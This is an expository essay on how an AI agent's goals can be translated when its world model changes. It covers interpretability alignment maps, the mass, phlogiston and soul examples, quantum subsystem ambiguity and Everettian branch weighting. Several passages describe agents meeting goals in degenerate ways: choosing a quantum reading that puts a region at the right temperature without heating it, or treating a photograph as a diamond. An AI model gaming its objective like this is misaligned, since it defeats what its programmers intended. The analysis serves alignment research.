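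Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. This suggests testing maps on new cases as a practical safeguard, since a map that captures something real in the network should work on them. But this test wouldn't exclude the human simulator, which can handle new videos well and fails only where people would be deceived.

### Restricting the maps

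The theorem no longer applies if alignment maps are restricted to simple ones, such as linear maps, and the experiments then give more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude that the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but said they could not justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case whether a linear map is appropriate.

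The restriction is justified if networks encode the variables in question linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although it mentions small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly use one. The lack of known examples is weak evidence for linear encoding, because researchers who mostly use linear methods will mostly find linear encodings. The paper also notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

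*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can make a feature with no effect appear to control a model's output. A language model should choose "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that the subject's gender appears to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

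In an invented example, the idle neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb's direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, with the verb changing at 0. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). The alignment map picks out the direction halfway between the two axes. Replacing the man's value along this direction with the woman's adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse exchange gives (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. Both exchanges give the verb that the false algorithm predicts, even though the model never uses gender to choose one. Exchanging one woman's value for another's would expose the error in this example, since the verb would stay singular where the false algorithm requires a plural. The researchers found features like this in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps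 only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Allowing only linear maps also excludes nothing in de Blanc's finite models, because φ is already a matrix there and a matrix can send any state to any other. The restriction matters only when states have coordinates, and then its effect depends on which coordinates the model uses. If a new model stores a quantity as z³ instead of z, its predictions need not change, but a linear map from z to the old variable is no longer linear in what the model stores. Restricting an agent to linear maps therefore assumes that the new model stores the old goal's variables in a form that a linear map can recover. That may well be true of a particular network, but the prediction equations give no reason to believe it.

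## When the new model contains nothing for the old goal to refer to

Agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly, and this often rules out an exact translation map. If φ satisfies the prediction equations, the old model, started from the translation of any new state, predicts each later reading as well as the new model does. So if no starting belief lets the old model match the new one's predictions, no exact map exists.

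### A cycle of two and a cycle of three

Suppose an agent's old model has two alternating states, a and b. The sensor shows A in state a and B in state b, so the model predicts A, B, A, B and so on. The agent instead sees A, A, B, over and over, and adopts a new model in which states 1, 2 and 3 repeat in that order and give the readings A, A and B.

The sensor equation forces φ to send states 1 and 2 to a, and state 3 to b. The transition equation then fails at state 1, because translating and then taking a step gives b, while taking a step and then translating gives a.

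A probabilistic map doesn't help. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which φ sends the three new states to a. A step of the old model turns a probability x into 1 − x, so the transition equation requires

x₂ = 1 − x₁, x₃ = 1 − x₂ and x₁ = 1 − x₃.

The first two conditions give x₃ = x₁, so the third gives x₁ = ½. The only solution sends every new state to an even mixture of a and b. This map is degenerate and gives each reading a probability of only one half. Each equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the solutions differ.

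The agent has to compromise. Suppose it adds up the squared errors and counts errors in the dynamics w times as heavily as errors in the readings. It then minimises

(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + x₃² + w[(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + (x₂ + x₃ − 1)² + (x₃ + x₁ − 1)²].

If the old goal was to be in state a, with U(a) = 1 and U(b) = 0, the x's are also the translated utilities.

| Weight on dynamics (w) | Utility of states 1 and 2 | Utility of state 3 | Difference |
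|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The difference is always 1/(1 + w). Suppose the agent later found a way to stop the cycle in state 1 rather than state 3, but had to give up 0.2 units of something else it valued to do so. It would make the trade with w = 1 and refuse it with w = 9.

Here the weighting changes only how strongly the agent prefers one state to another, but it can also decide what the agent pursues. Suppose an old model contains gold, which looks yellow and survives nitric acid, and chalk, which looks white and dissolves. The agent then discovers pyrite, which looks yellow and dissolves. Let φ send pyrite to gold with probability g and to chalk otherwise, and leave everything else as it was. The old model will then get pyrite's colour wrong with probability 1 − g and the effect of the acid wrong with probability g. If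 these errors cost s and t, the total is

s(1 − g) + tg.

When colour matters more (s > t), the best map has g = 1, and an agent that wants gold will collect pyrite. When the acid matters more, the best map has g = 0 and the agent will leave pyrite alone.

De Blanc's criterion weights every term equally but has a separate dynamics term for each action, so the sensor counts for less as the number of actions grows. In the pyrite example, equal weights produce a tie. If the agent gets a second bottle of acid and counts using it as another action, the tie breaks and the criterion maps pyrite to chalk.

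### What Newton's "mass" referred to

De Blanc expects φ to be nearly an isomorphism because both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. But an old model can predict well over a wide range and still use a concept that matches nothing exactly. In Newtonian physics, each body has a single number for its mass, which governs how it responds to forces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains. Special relativity offers two successors. A body's *rest mass*, m, is the same for every observer. Its *relativistic mass* grows with its speed v:

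M = m / √(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.6 times the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, and also that a body's mass is the same for all observers. Relativistic mass fits the first belief. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, and multiplying that by its velocity gives its actual momentum, 0.75 kg × c. Rest mass would give only 0.6 kg × c, but it fits the second belief because it is the same for all observers. To say that Newton meant one of them, we would have to rank one belief above the other, and nothing in the Newtonians' use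 of the word did that. Field concluded, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that "mass" partially referred to both. On his account, a Newtonian's statement is true if it holds for both quantities, and false if it holds for neither.

Field later drew a parallel with weight in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. People who have not yet distinguished mass from weight might compare a 3 kg rock on the Moon, which weighs about 5 newtons, with a 1 kg rock on Earth, which weighs about 10. There is no fact about which is "heavier" in their sense of the word. A rock with both more mass and more weight than another is definitely heavier. Newton in effect discovered that this concept was ambiguous, and Einstein discovered another ambiguity in the concept Newton replaced it with.

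An agent that wants as much mass as possible should fetch another kilogram of rock under either translation. But accelerating a 1 kg rock to 60% of the speed of light adds 0.25 to the agent's utility under relativistic mass and nothing under rest mass. The acceleration takes about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ joules, more than half a year's output from a one-gigawatt power station.

Each translation is also incomplete. Relativistic mass depends on the observer, so if the agent measures speeds relative to itself, it can make everything else more massive by accelerating itself. Rest mass depends on what counts as one body. If two 1 kg rocks fly in opposite directions, each at 0.6 times the speed of light, their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the rest mass of the pair as a single system is 2.5 kg. An agent that counts the pair as one body would therefore also have a reason to speed them up.

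Some physicists and philosophers think there is a right answer. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, argues that relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of the object, which favors rest mass. In a passage translated by Petkov in *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein says it is better to use only rest mass, because he saw no clear definition of M, the mass that grows with speed. The nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, describes the choice of which quantity inherits the old word as "somewhat arbitrary". Even if physicists have a good reason to prefer one usage, we can't infer from it what the programmer wanted. Someone who wanted material to build with would probably choose rest mass, but someone who wanted an object that was hard to deflect might prefer the quantity that grows with speed.

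### Reduction, multiple realisability and incommensurability

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes several ways the old and new models can be related. In a *reduction*, a "bridge law" connects an old category to a new one, as when physicists identify heat with molecular motion, and the agent can replace one with the other. In *multiple realisability*, many different arrangements in the new model correspond to one old category. For example, people and chimpanzees can both feel pain, although their brains differ. An agent that knows only some of the arrangements might not realise that others exist.

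Pärnpuu considers *incommensurability* the hardest case. The term comes from the philosophers of science Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn. Feyerabend held that the concepts of two very general theories may have no logical relation, even though both explain the same observations. Pärnpuu thinks an agent would then need some understanding of the theories themselves, but leaves open what that would involve.

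Kuhn called two theories incommensurable if there is no common language into which both can be fully translated. He allowed that a skilled human translator could still achieve something, but denied that there is a manual which gives, for each expression and context, a substitute that preserves truth. A translation map is such a manual for states. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that many conflicting manuals could fit all the evidence about what speakers mean. Kuhn thought most of Quine's arguments could equally well support the opposite conclusion, that often no manual fits.

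But a goal may need much less than a full translation. Either of the two relativistic masses will do for most practical instructions about mass, because they are nearly equal at ordinary speeds. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 km per second, they differ by about five parts in a billion, so a programmer who wanted a ton of gravel would not notice which translation the agent had chosen.

### Phlogiston, simultaneity and souls

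Some terms have no single successor, even approximately. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but some goals about it can still be translated. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, discusses a theorem about an old theory that succeeded in a domain where its replacement also succeeds. Under certain conditions, the old theory must contain expressions that were responsible for its success and correspond to expressions in the new one. Phlogiston theory is one of his examples. The goal "stop this timber from releasing its phlogiston" obviously translates to "stop this timber from combining with oxygen".

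"Collect as much phlogiston as possible" is much harder to translate. Chemists thought charcoal was rich in phlogiston because it left little ash, and Henry Cavendish thought hydrogen was phlogiston itself. The agent could stockpile charcoal or hydrogen, or it could pump the oxygen out of a room, since chemists believed that air in which nothing would burn was full of phlogiston. Each option preserves part of the old theory, but none is what the goal described.

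Relativity has replacements for absolute simultaneity, but none of them does everything the old concept did. Suppose an agent must make two space probes fire at the same moment. The probes are at rest relative to each other and four light years apart. If they fire together in their own frame, then in the frame of a ship flying along the line between them at 0.6 of light speed, they fire three years apart (1.25 × 0.6 × 4). The agent could choose a frame, as with the cargo at rest. It could also require only that no signal could travel from one firing to the other, which is true in every frame if it is true in one. Unlike simultaneity, this relation is not transitive, since a signal may be able to travel from event X to event Z even if none can travel between X and Y or between Y and Z. But it is enough if the programmer wanted neither probe to learn of the other's firing before firing itself.

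Suppose an agent's goal is to protect souls, and its old model says that the soul thinks, feels and survives death. In a new model based on neurons, brain activity does the thinking and feeling but stops at death. If the agent transfers its goal to brain activity, it acquires a strong reason to prevent deaths, which it may not have had before because death did the soul no harm in the old model. Most people would prefer the new goal, but it can lead to very different actions from the old one.

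### Giving the goal up

The simplest response is to let the goal lapse, and sometimes this is clearly right. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval programmer who blames witches for disease and builds a machine to eradicate them. If the machine later adopts a model of the world without witches, nobody should want it to look for whatever in that model is most similar to a witch.

However, an agent that drops one goal will still pursue its others. If it had cared mainly about souls and slightly about keeping churches well lit, it would now care only about the lighting. Giving up a goal also may not stop it from influencing the agent. Let ε be the probability that the agent still assigns to the old model. Suppose the lapsed goal gives every outcome in the new model the same value k, and the agent has no other goals. The expected utility of an action x is then

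ε E_old[U | x] + (1 − ε)k.

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice. If ε is above zero, however small, the agent will act as if it were certain of the old model, and may search for phlogiston. Pärnpuu describes a similar worry from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a diamond maximiser might decide the world was still made of indivisible atoms and treat its evidence for smaller particles as an illusion. The agent becomes indifferent only if ε is exactly zero. This happens in the example with two and three states, because in the old model A can never follow A. If the old sensor made occasional errors, ε would shrink but never reach zero.

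In 2012, Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, suggested that humans should seriously consider the possibility of giving up. Evolution assembled our everyday picture of the world from many unrelated parts, and there may be no principled way to carry values from it to physics. But the failure of one kind of map is not enough to establish this. The goal of keeping timber from losing its phlogiston survives, and so does the reason for hunting witches, which was to prevent disease.

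### Passing the goal to a successor

Alternatively, the goal could pass to whatever in the new model plays most of the role that the old object played. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* applies a version of this idea to scientific language. A theory introduces new terms alongside words that people already understand, and each new term names whatever plays the role the theory describes. If nothing fits exactly, the term can name something that comes close enough. But Lewis requires the fit to be unique, so if two things fit equally well, the term names neither. Field would say that it partially refers to both.

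The role also has to be specific enough to exclude bad candidates. Hao discusses a dilemma in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. If a term refers only to what fits its description, most terms fail to refer when the theory changes. If it refers to whatever caused the observations that led people to introduce it, reference becomes too easy. For instance, oxygen was involved in the fires that phlogiston was supposed to explain. If an agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston identified it with oxygen on these grounds, it would collect the gas that Joseph Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston.

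Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a stricter test for physics, namely whether one can specify a term's referent within the range where the old theory is accurate. This gives an agent a reason to distrust terms whose supposed referents lie outside that range. The test doesn't seem to help choose between the two kinds of mass, though, because they are almost the same where Newton's theory is accurate.

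Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* recommends transferring value to whatever a valuable thing turns out to consist of, and also discusses theories that were wrong. Suppose people who value warmth come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and conclude that caloric is what makes warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could stop valuing warmth, or look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers returning to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to the motion of particles. He suggests the same for someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

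He admits that all these responses are consistent. Someone who had completely stopped valuing warmth would see no reason to start again. He is appealing to people who are still confused, most of whom won't think it sensible to end up valuing nothing. That appeal is reasonable for human beings, but an artificial agent may have no earlier feeling to return to. If its programmers wrote "maximise caloric" and nothing else, it can only rely on *their* reasons, which the utility function does not contain.

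It is also unclear how far back to trace the reasons for a goal. The witch-hunting machine should probably switch to fighting disease, but the programmer presumably disliked disease because it causes suffering and death, and each step back gives a broader goal. One also cannot discard every value that depended on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky points out that opposition to slavery drew historically on the belief that God had created all souls equal, and few people would want to lose that opposition along with the belief. Arbital introduces a related theory, about what people would want if they knew all the facts, by asking whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. You probably should if they are thirsty, but not if they are baking an orange cake.

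### Keeping the old model

Wei Dai thinks people mostly avoid translating their goals. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, with a utility function defined on coins and furniture. A prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer gets the inputs it was defined on. According to Dai, people who learn physics avoid this problem because they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and inanimate things, leave their values attached to it, and use physics only for particular predictions. For example, an engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a hospital scanner without deciding which particle movements constitute pain.

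The wiki article *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of one. Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, since the new picture of the world leaves out God but keeps the same people and objects. One reply is that the loss could still be enormous for someone who derived every duty from God's commands, but Dai doubts that anyone's values have this structure.

Dai calls the human method "rather clever", but he doesn't expect it to work in a future where people might run as software, exist in many copies or merge with one another. The everyday model has no settled way to count such people. His follow-up, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, observes that our values also seem to give no answer for some situations that the everyday model can describe, such as those involving unimaginably large numbers of people. Keeping the old model doesn't help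 with these cases.

For an artificial agent, the method has a more basic problem. The agent could predict with the new model and judge the results with the old one, but it would need some way to represent what had happened in the old model. If it supplies only sensor readings, it becomes the human simulator, and a good photograph of a diamond will count as a diamond. The agent may not be able to interpret the readings with the old model at all. In the example with two and three states, the old model gives the series A, A a probability of zero, so the agent would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes' rule.

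If the agent instead supplies a description of the scene, something must first find the old objects in the new model. Dai's robot could keep collecting change if a program identified the particles in each coin. Writing that program is feasible when the particles have definite positions and stay together in coin-shaped lumps, but a quantum state does not include a list of particles and their positions.

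## Finding classical objects in a quantum state

The agent in de Blanc's opening example must keep a region at a certain temperature. In its classical model, the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms, so the agent can list the atoms in the region, compute ½mv² for each, and take the average. Once it adopts a quantum model, it has to find atoms, positions and speeds in a description that may consist only of a vector and a matrix.

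### A vector, a matrix and two atoms

The *state vector*, ψ, is a list of complex numbers, or amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to 1. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is a matrix that determines how ψ changes:

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0),

where ħ is a constant of nature. The eigenvalues of H are the energies the system can have.

The amplitudes are defined only relative to a *basis*, a set of perpendicular directions that serve as axes, so the same vector has different amplitudes in different bases. We must also choose how to divide the space into *subsystems*. Physicists call this division a tensor product structure. A four-dimensional space can describe one object with four states or two objects with two states each, and there are infinitely many ways to divide it into two such objects.

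Suppose there are two atoms, A and B, and each is either unexcited (0) or excited (1). Physicists write |10⟩ for the vector in which A is certainly excited and B certainly is not. Let the atoms interact so that an excitation passes from one to the other and back. If they start in |10⟩, their later state is

cos θ |10⟩ − i sin θ |01⟩,

where θ grows steadily with time. (This leaves out an overall phase, which affects no measurement.) The probability that A is excited is cos²θ. When θ reaches 45 degrees, the atoms share the excitation equally and are *entangled*, which means that neither has a state vector of its own. At 90 degrees, the excitation has moved to B.

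"Keep A excited" is a simplified version of the temperature goal. To evaluate it, the agent needs a basis, to know which vectors count as excited, and a division into subsystems, to know which excitation is A's. For a real temperature, the agent must also know which matrices represent each atom's position, to tell whether the atom is in the region, and which represent its momentum, to calculate its kinetic energy. Textbook quantum theory supplies this information in separate postulates.

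### Carrying the atoms along

The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh think these extra postulates are unnecessary. They hold that the list of possible energies and the components of one vector completely describe the world, and that everything else, including space, emerges from them. If so, an agent with a quantum model could in principle work out what its atoms were from these alone. Stoica (2022) argues in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* that this is impossible.

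His argument uses *unitary* transformations, which preserve lengths and angles, as rotations do. Evolution for a fixed time is one of them. Let U be the evolution of the two atoms through some angle θ, and use its inverse to define two new atoms, A′ and B′:

|1′0′⟩ = U⁻¹|10⟩ = cos θ |10⟩ + i sin θ |01⟩

|0′1′⟩ = U⁻¹|01⟩ = cos θ |01⟩ + i sin θ |10⟩.

U commutes with H, meaning that the order in which we apply them makes no difference. H therefore has exactly the same form in terms of A′ and B′ as in terms of A and B, and an excitation passes between the new atoms at the same rate. Nothing in H marks A and B as the real atoms. But the old vector |10⟩ is now

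cos θ |1′0′⟩ − i sin θ |0′1′⟩,

which is the state that the atoms were going to reach later. At 90 degrees, the vector that has A excited has B′ excited and A′ unexcited. So one vector can satisfy the goal on one reading and fail it on another.

To state the theorem in general, suppose that a rule takes H and ψ and returns a structure T, such as a basis, a division into subsystems or a three-dimensional space. The rule can't depend on a choice of axes, since preferred axes would be an extra ingredient. If we transform H and ψ by a unitary S, the rule must therefore return the transformed structure:

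T(SHS⁻¹, Sψ) = S T(H, ψ).

Now choose an S that commutes with H. Then SHS⁻¹ is just H, so

T(H, Sψ) = S T(H, ψ).

The structure for Sψ is thus related to Sψ as the structure for ψ is related to ψ. Any question that we answer by comparing a vector with its structure, such as how much energy is in the region, has the same answer for both vectors. Stoica calls a structure *physically relevant* if some comparison of this kind distinguishes two physically different states that H alone does not distinguish. A structure that the rule determines uniquely cannot do this, so if a structure is physically relevant, other structures must also meet the same conditions. His proof also covers structures that are unique only up to harmless changes, such as a rotation of space. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument that a rule which ignores labels cannot choose between two lamps.

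Time evolution always supplies a suitable S, because e^(−iHt/ħ) commutes with H. So for any time t, there is a structure in which the present vector looks the way the vector at time t looks in the original structure. Stoica calls this "passive" travel in time. If the region was ever at the right temperature, or ever will be, some equally good reading of ψ puts it at that temperature now. An agent free to choose its reading could achieve its goal by choosing that one, without turning on the heating.

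A shift in time keeps the same history but changes its dates. It wouldn't affect a goal about the average temperature over all time, though it would affect one about noon tomorrow. Stoica considers whether readings might differ only by such shifts, in which case spacetime would be unique even though space at a given moment was not. This is nearly true for a finite system whose energies have no whole-number relations, since its evolution comes arbitrarily close to every unitary that commutes with H. But he objects that even then the slices of space would have no unique order that could serve as time. Real systems also have repeated energies and continuous ranges of energies, which allow readings on which ψ describes events that never happen on the original reading.

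According to Stoica, the philosopher Simon Saunders has suggested accepting all these readings together. An agent that did so might average its goal over them. For the two atoms, if all four energies are different, averaging "A is excited" over every unitary that commutes with H gives half the total number of excitations. The agent would then no longer care which atom was excited, and the exchange between the atoms never changes the total. If a goal is the average value of any measurable quantity, averaging over the readings replaces that quantity with one that H conserves.

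### Subsystems from the Hamiltonian alone

Carroll and Singh's argument relies on a 2019 theorem by Jordan Cotler and colleagues. Physicists usually use *local* Hamiltonians, in which each interaction involves only a few subsystems. Most Hamiltonians aren't exactly local under any division into subsystems. According to the theorem, if the subsystems are equal in size and each interaction involves few enough of them, then almost all local Hamiltonians have essentially only one division that makes them local, provided that at least one Hamiltonian does. Cotler and colleagues did not prove that such a Hamiltonian always exists, but they found examples in simulations. Carroll and Singh then treat the subsystems as places, connect those that interact, and put two places closer together the more information each carries about the other in ψ.

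The word "essentially" causes the difficulty because, as Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) explain in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, the theorem counts two divisions as the same if a unitary that commutes with H turns one into the other. By this standard, A and B are the same division as A′ and B′. Soulas and colleagues think this is reasonable as long as H is the only other thing in the theory, but they also think physicists have widely misread the theorem as selecting a single division. Once ψ matters too, the choice between these divisions has consequences, because they give ψ different patterns of entanglement and therefore, on Carroll and Singh's method, different distances between places.

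With ten two-state subsystems, the unitaries that commute with H have at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 free parameters, while those that leave a given division unchanged have only 31. Each local division therefore belongs to a family of alternative divisions with at least 993 parameters.

Some Hamiltonians have local divisions that differ even by the theorem's generous standard of sameness. Soulas and colleagues mention a chain of spins, or tiny magnets, in which neighbours interact and an external field acts on each spin. One can define new spins that record whether two neighbouring old spins point the same way. In terms of the new spins, H still involves at most two spins at a time, but the field and the interaction have swapped roles. An agent told to flip one spin might end up changing whether two neighbours point the same way.

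Locality in this sense also has little to do with distance. If each spin in the chain interacted with the one a thousand places along, every interaction would still involve only two spins.

### A unique division and how it changes

Soulas and colleagues accept that H alone cannot determine a single division, but they dispute Stoica's claim about H and ψ together. They argue that his construction changes ψ into Sψ, so it leaves open whether H and one particular ψ could determine a division. They prove that this is possible if no two energies are equal and ψ has some component along every energy eigenvector. (The state |10⟩ does not qualify, because it has no component along |00⟩ or |11⟩.)

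Under these conditions, every vector in the space is a linear combination of ψ, Hψ, H²ψ and so on. The coefficients identify each vector without reference to any axes. One can then list the entanglement entropy of each subsystem for every set of coefficients. The entropy is zero if the subsystem has a state vector of its own, and grows as the subsystem becomes more entangled with the rest. At most one division into subsystems is consistent with the whole list, because the list identifies all the unentangled vectors, and two different divisions never have the same set of unentangled vectors.

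Soulas and colleagues offer this as a proof of principle. They concede that their condition's physical meaning is less obvious than locality's, that many lists fit no division, and that someone must specify the number and sizes of the subsystems beforehand. Their proof, like the theorem of Cotler and colleagues, applies only to finite-dimensional spaces.

Stoica replied in March 2026 with *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*. One of his objections is that every division has a list that selects it, so choosing the list amounts to choosing the division. He compares this to fixing the masses of the elementary particles by hand and then claiming that they emerge.

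Stoica's main objection is that if we apply the same list again an hour later, the division will have moved along with the state vector, by the equation for T(H, Sψ). The entanglement between subsystems would then never change, although experiments show that it does. A thermostat that used this division would never register a change in temperature. One can avoid this by changing the list over time in exactly the right way, or by applying it at one special moment and keeping the resulting division from then on. Stoica argues that either option just adds a fixed division to the theory indirectly.

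This objection seems right. Soulas and colleagues do construct a unique division for each ψ, but it is not physically relevant in Stoica's sense, so it doesn't contradict his theorem. They are also right that H and ψ can determine a division at a single moment, once someone specifies a suitable condition. An agent could apply the condition at the moment its programmer wrote the goal, and keep that division afterwards. But the programmer would have to supply the moment and the list, and anyone who could write the list would already know what the subsystems were.

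### Decoherence

Many physicists and philosophers hold that *decoherence* explains why the world looks classical. Suppose an object is in a superposition of two places, a|here⟩ + b|there⟩. Air molecules and light bounce off it differently in each place, so the object and its surroundings soon reach the state

a|here⟩|E₁⟩ + b|there⟩|E₂⟩,

where E₁ and E₂ are the resulting states of the surroundings. Interference between the two places is proportional to the overlap of E₁ and E₂, which quickly becomes almost zero. From then on, the two terms behave like separate alternatives. Superpositions of different places are fragile in this way because forces depend on distance, whereas an object with a fairly definite position is stable.

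This explains well why nobody sees a table in two places, but it assumes a particular division into system (the table) and environment (its surroundings), as Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*. They keep the Hamiltonian fixed and look for any divisions, perhaps several, that give a nearly classical description. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) constructs a Hamiltonian with a family of equally good divisions. Decoherence singles out definite positions in each division, but the positions differ from one division to another. Quantum Darwinism, which Touil, Anza and colleagues develop further in *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*, explains classical facts by the many copies of them in the environment. It too needs an environment, already divided into fragments that can carry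 the copies.

Stoica argues that requiring the system and its environment to start out unentangled can still leave infinitely many possible divisions, even for two two-state systems. And if the state vector never collapses, a system that has interacted with its surroundings should already be entangled with them.

Even with the division settled, the result depends on the interactions. Filatov and Auzinsh argue that some environments could drive large objects towards stable superpositions of different places. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the state. *The preferred basis problem in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) concludes that this interpretation must add something to pure quantum mechanics.

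David Wallace, a leading defender of the many-worlds interpretation, treats classical objects in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) as patterns in the quantum state, which can be real without an exact definition. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a precise basis. Temperature is a vague pattern too, since a single atom does not have one, and small changes in what counts as an atom would hardly affect an average over billions of billions of them. But Stoica's rivals can differ by any amount. A′ can be unexcited when A is excited, and vague boundaries do not explain why A is the right atom. Wallace's and Stoica's views may still be compatible. Stoica cites the same work by Wallace for the claim that decoherence solves the basis problem and for the view that the theory needs space and a division into subsystems to begin with.

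### Many consistent sets of histories

The *consistent histories* approach describes a quantum system by its possible histories. A history is a series of answers to questions about the system at different times. To calculate a history's probability, one lets ψ evolve and, at each question, keeps only the part of it that agrees with the history's answer. The squared length of what remains at the end is the probability. A set of alternative histories is *consistent* if the remaining vectors for different histories are perpendicular, since their probabilities then add up correctly. (Some versions use a slightly weaker condition.)

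In 1996, Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent argued that this condition is far too weak to pick out the classical world. The same H and ψ have a huge number of consistent sets, and most look nothing like everyday experience. A set that has been nearly classical until now also has many consistent continuations in which it does not stay that way.

The two atoms show how this can happen. Suppose that A is certainly excited at noon. About a later moment, we could ask which atom is excited, or whether the pair is in the state (|10⟩ + |01⟩)/√2 or (|10⟩ − |01⟩)/√2. Each question splits a single vector into perpendicular parts, so both continuations are consistent. In the second, each answer has probability one half, and there is no fact about which atom is excited. The approach doesn't allow us to combine them, and consistency gives no reason to prefer the first.

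This problem would remain even if everybody agreed on which atom was A. But it is less serious for an agent with a goal than for a physicist who wants to explain why people experience a classical world. Once the agent knows which quantity is A's energy, the goal determines which questions to ask. Decoherence then helps by making the answers to questions about large objects nearly consistent, so that the probabilities of different temperatures add up. However, it does not establish which quantity is the temperature.

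### Starting from a thermometer

So the agent needs something besides H and ψ that connects at least some matrices to measurable quantities. De Blanc's framework already has this connection, because actions and sensor readings keep their identities when the model changes. Stoica describes a similar connection in Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which treats the measuring device as classical. The parts of the device have definite positions, and we can learn a particle's position from its interaction with them.

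Suppose the agent has a sensor that detects whether A is excited, and its new model specifies the matrix for this measurement. A rival reading must then leave both H and the sensor's matrix unchanged. If the four energies are different, the only unitaries that do this multiply |00⟩ and |11⟩ each by its own phase, and |10⟩ and |01⟩ by a shared phase. Some of these still change the division into subsystems, because they turn unentangled states into entangled ones. But none of them changes which states have A excited or which have B excited. The agent can therefore translate a goal about either atom uniquely, even though the sensor only detects A and the division is still ambiguous. If the agent's actions switch on different interactions, a rival reading must also leave each of those unchanged, so there are even fewer rivals.

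Classical mechanics also relies on a connection of this kind. Stoica points out that it too allows transformations that mix positions and momenta, and physicists don't worry about them because they take the theory to be about real things. The programmer who wrote the temperature goal had already decided which variables in the classical model were positions. An agent that learned quantum mechanics from experiments would probably have a similar connection in its new model, since it would have adopted that model to predict its instruments' readings.

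Finding classical objects is harder if the new model describes the whole universe, including the agent, by one state vector ψ. The agent then has to find the thermometer in ψ too, and Stoica's theorem applies to it as well. Someone or something has to identify at least one instrument using information that the mathematics doesn't contain. Starting from that instrument, the agent can use known interactions to locate particles, and decoherence to recognise the stable structures that its old model represented as atoms. If the state vector never collapses, the agent may then find one branch in which the region is at the right temperature and another in which it is too cold.

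## Weighing the branches of an Everettian world

Suppose an agent has found the classical objects and branches in its quantum state. If the state vector never collapses, as Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement with two possible results leads to branches with each result, and the agent has successors in all of them. The old utility function U assigns a number to a single history, but every action now leads to many histories that all happen.

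Suppose act A leads to a branch with Born weight 0.9, where U is 10, and a branch with weight 0.1, where U is 0. Act B leads only to branches where U is 6. Here are four ways to extend U.

| Rule | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the branches by Born weight | 9 | 6 |
| Average the branches, counting each equally | 5 | 6 |
| Take the value of the worst branch | 0 | 6 |
| Take the Born average, minus half the gap between best and worst | 4 | 6 |

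All four rules agree with U when there is only one history, so U gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Rules that depend on the worst branch have a practical defect. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that any intention has a small chance of failing, so in an Everettian world some of the agent's successors carry it out and others don't. Act B must then have a branch in which it goes wrong. If that branch has a weight of one in a million and a value of 0, the two acts tie at 0 under the worst-branch rule. The rule that penalises the gap now scores B at about 3 and ranks A above it. The Born average for B falls only from 6 to 5.999994.

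### Counting branches

Counting branches lets irrelevant events change A's average, though it looks fair because every branch is equally real and nobody inside a branch can feel its weight. Suppose the successor in A's good branch makes an irrelevant measurement with three possible results. There are now three branches worth 10 and one worth 0, so counting gives A an average of 7.5 and ranks it above B. Nothing the old goal referred to has changed. The Born average is still 9, because the three new weights add up to 0.9.

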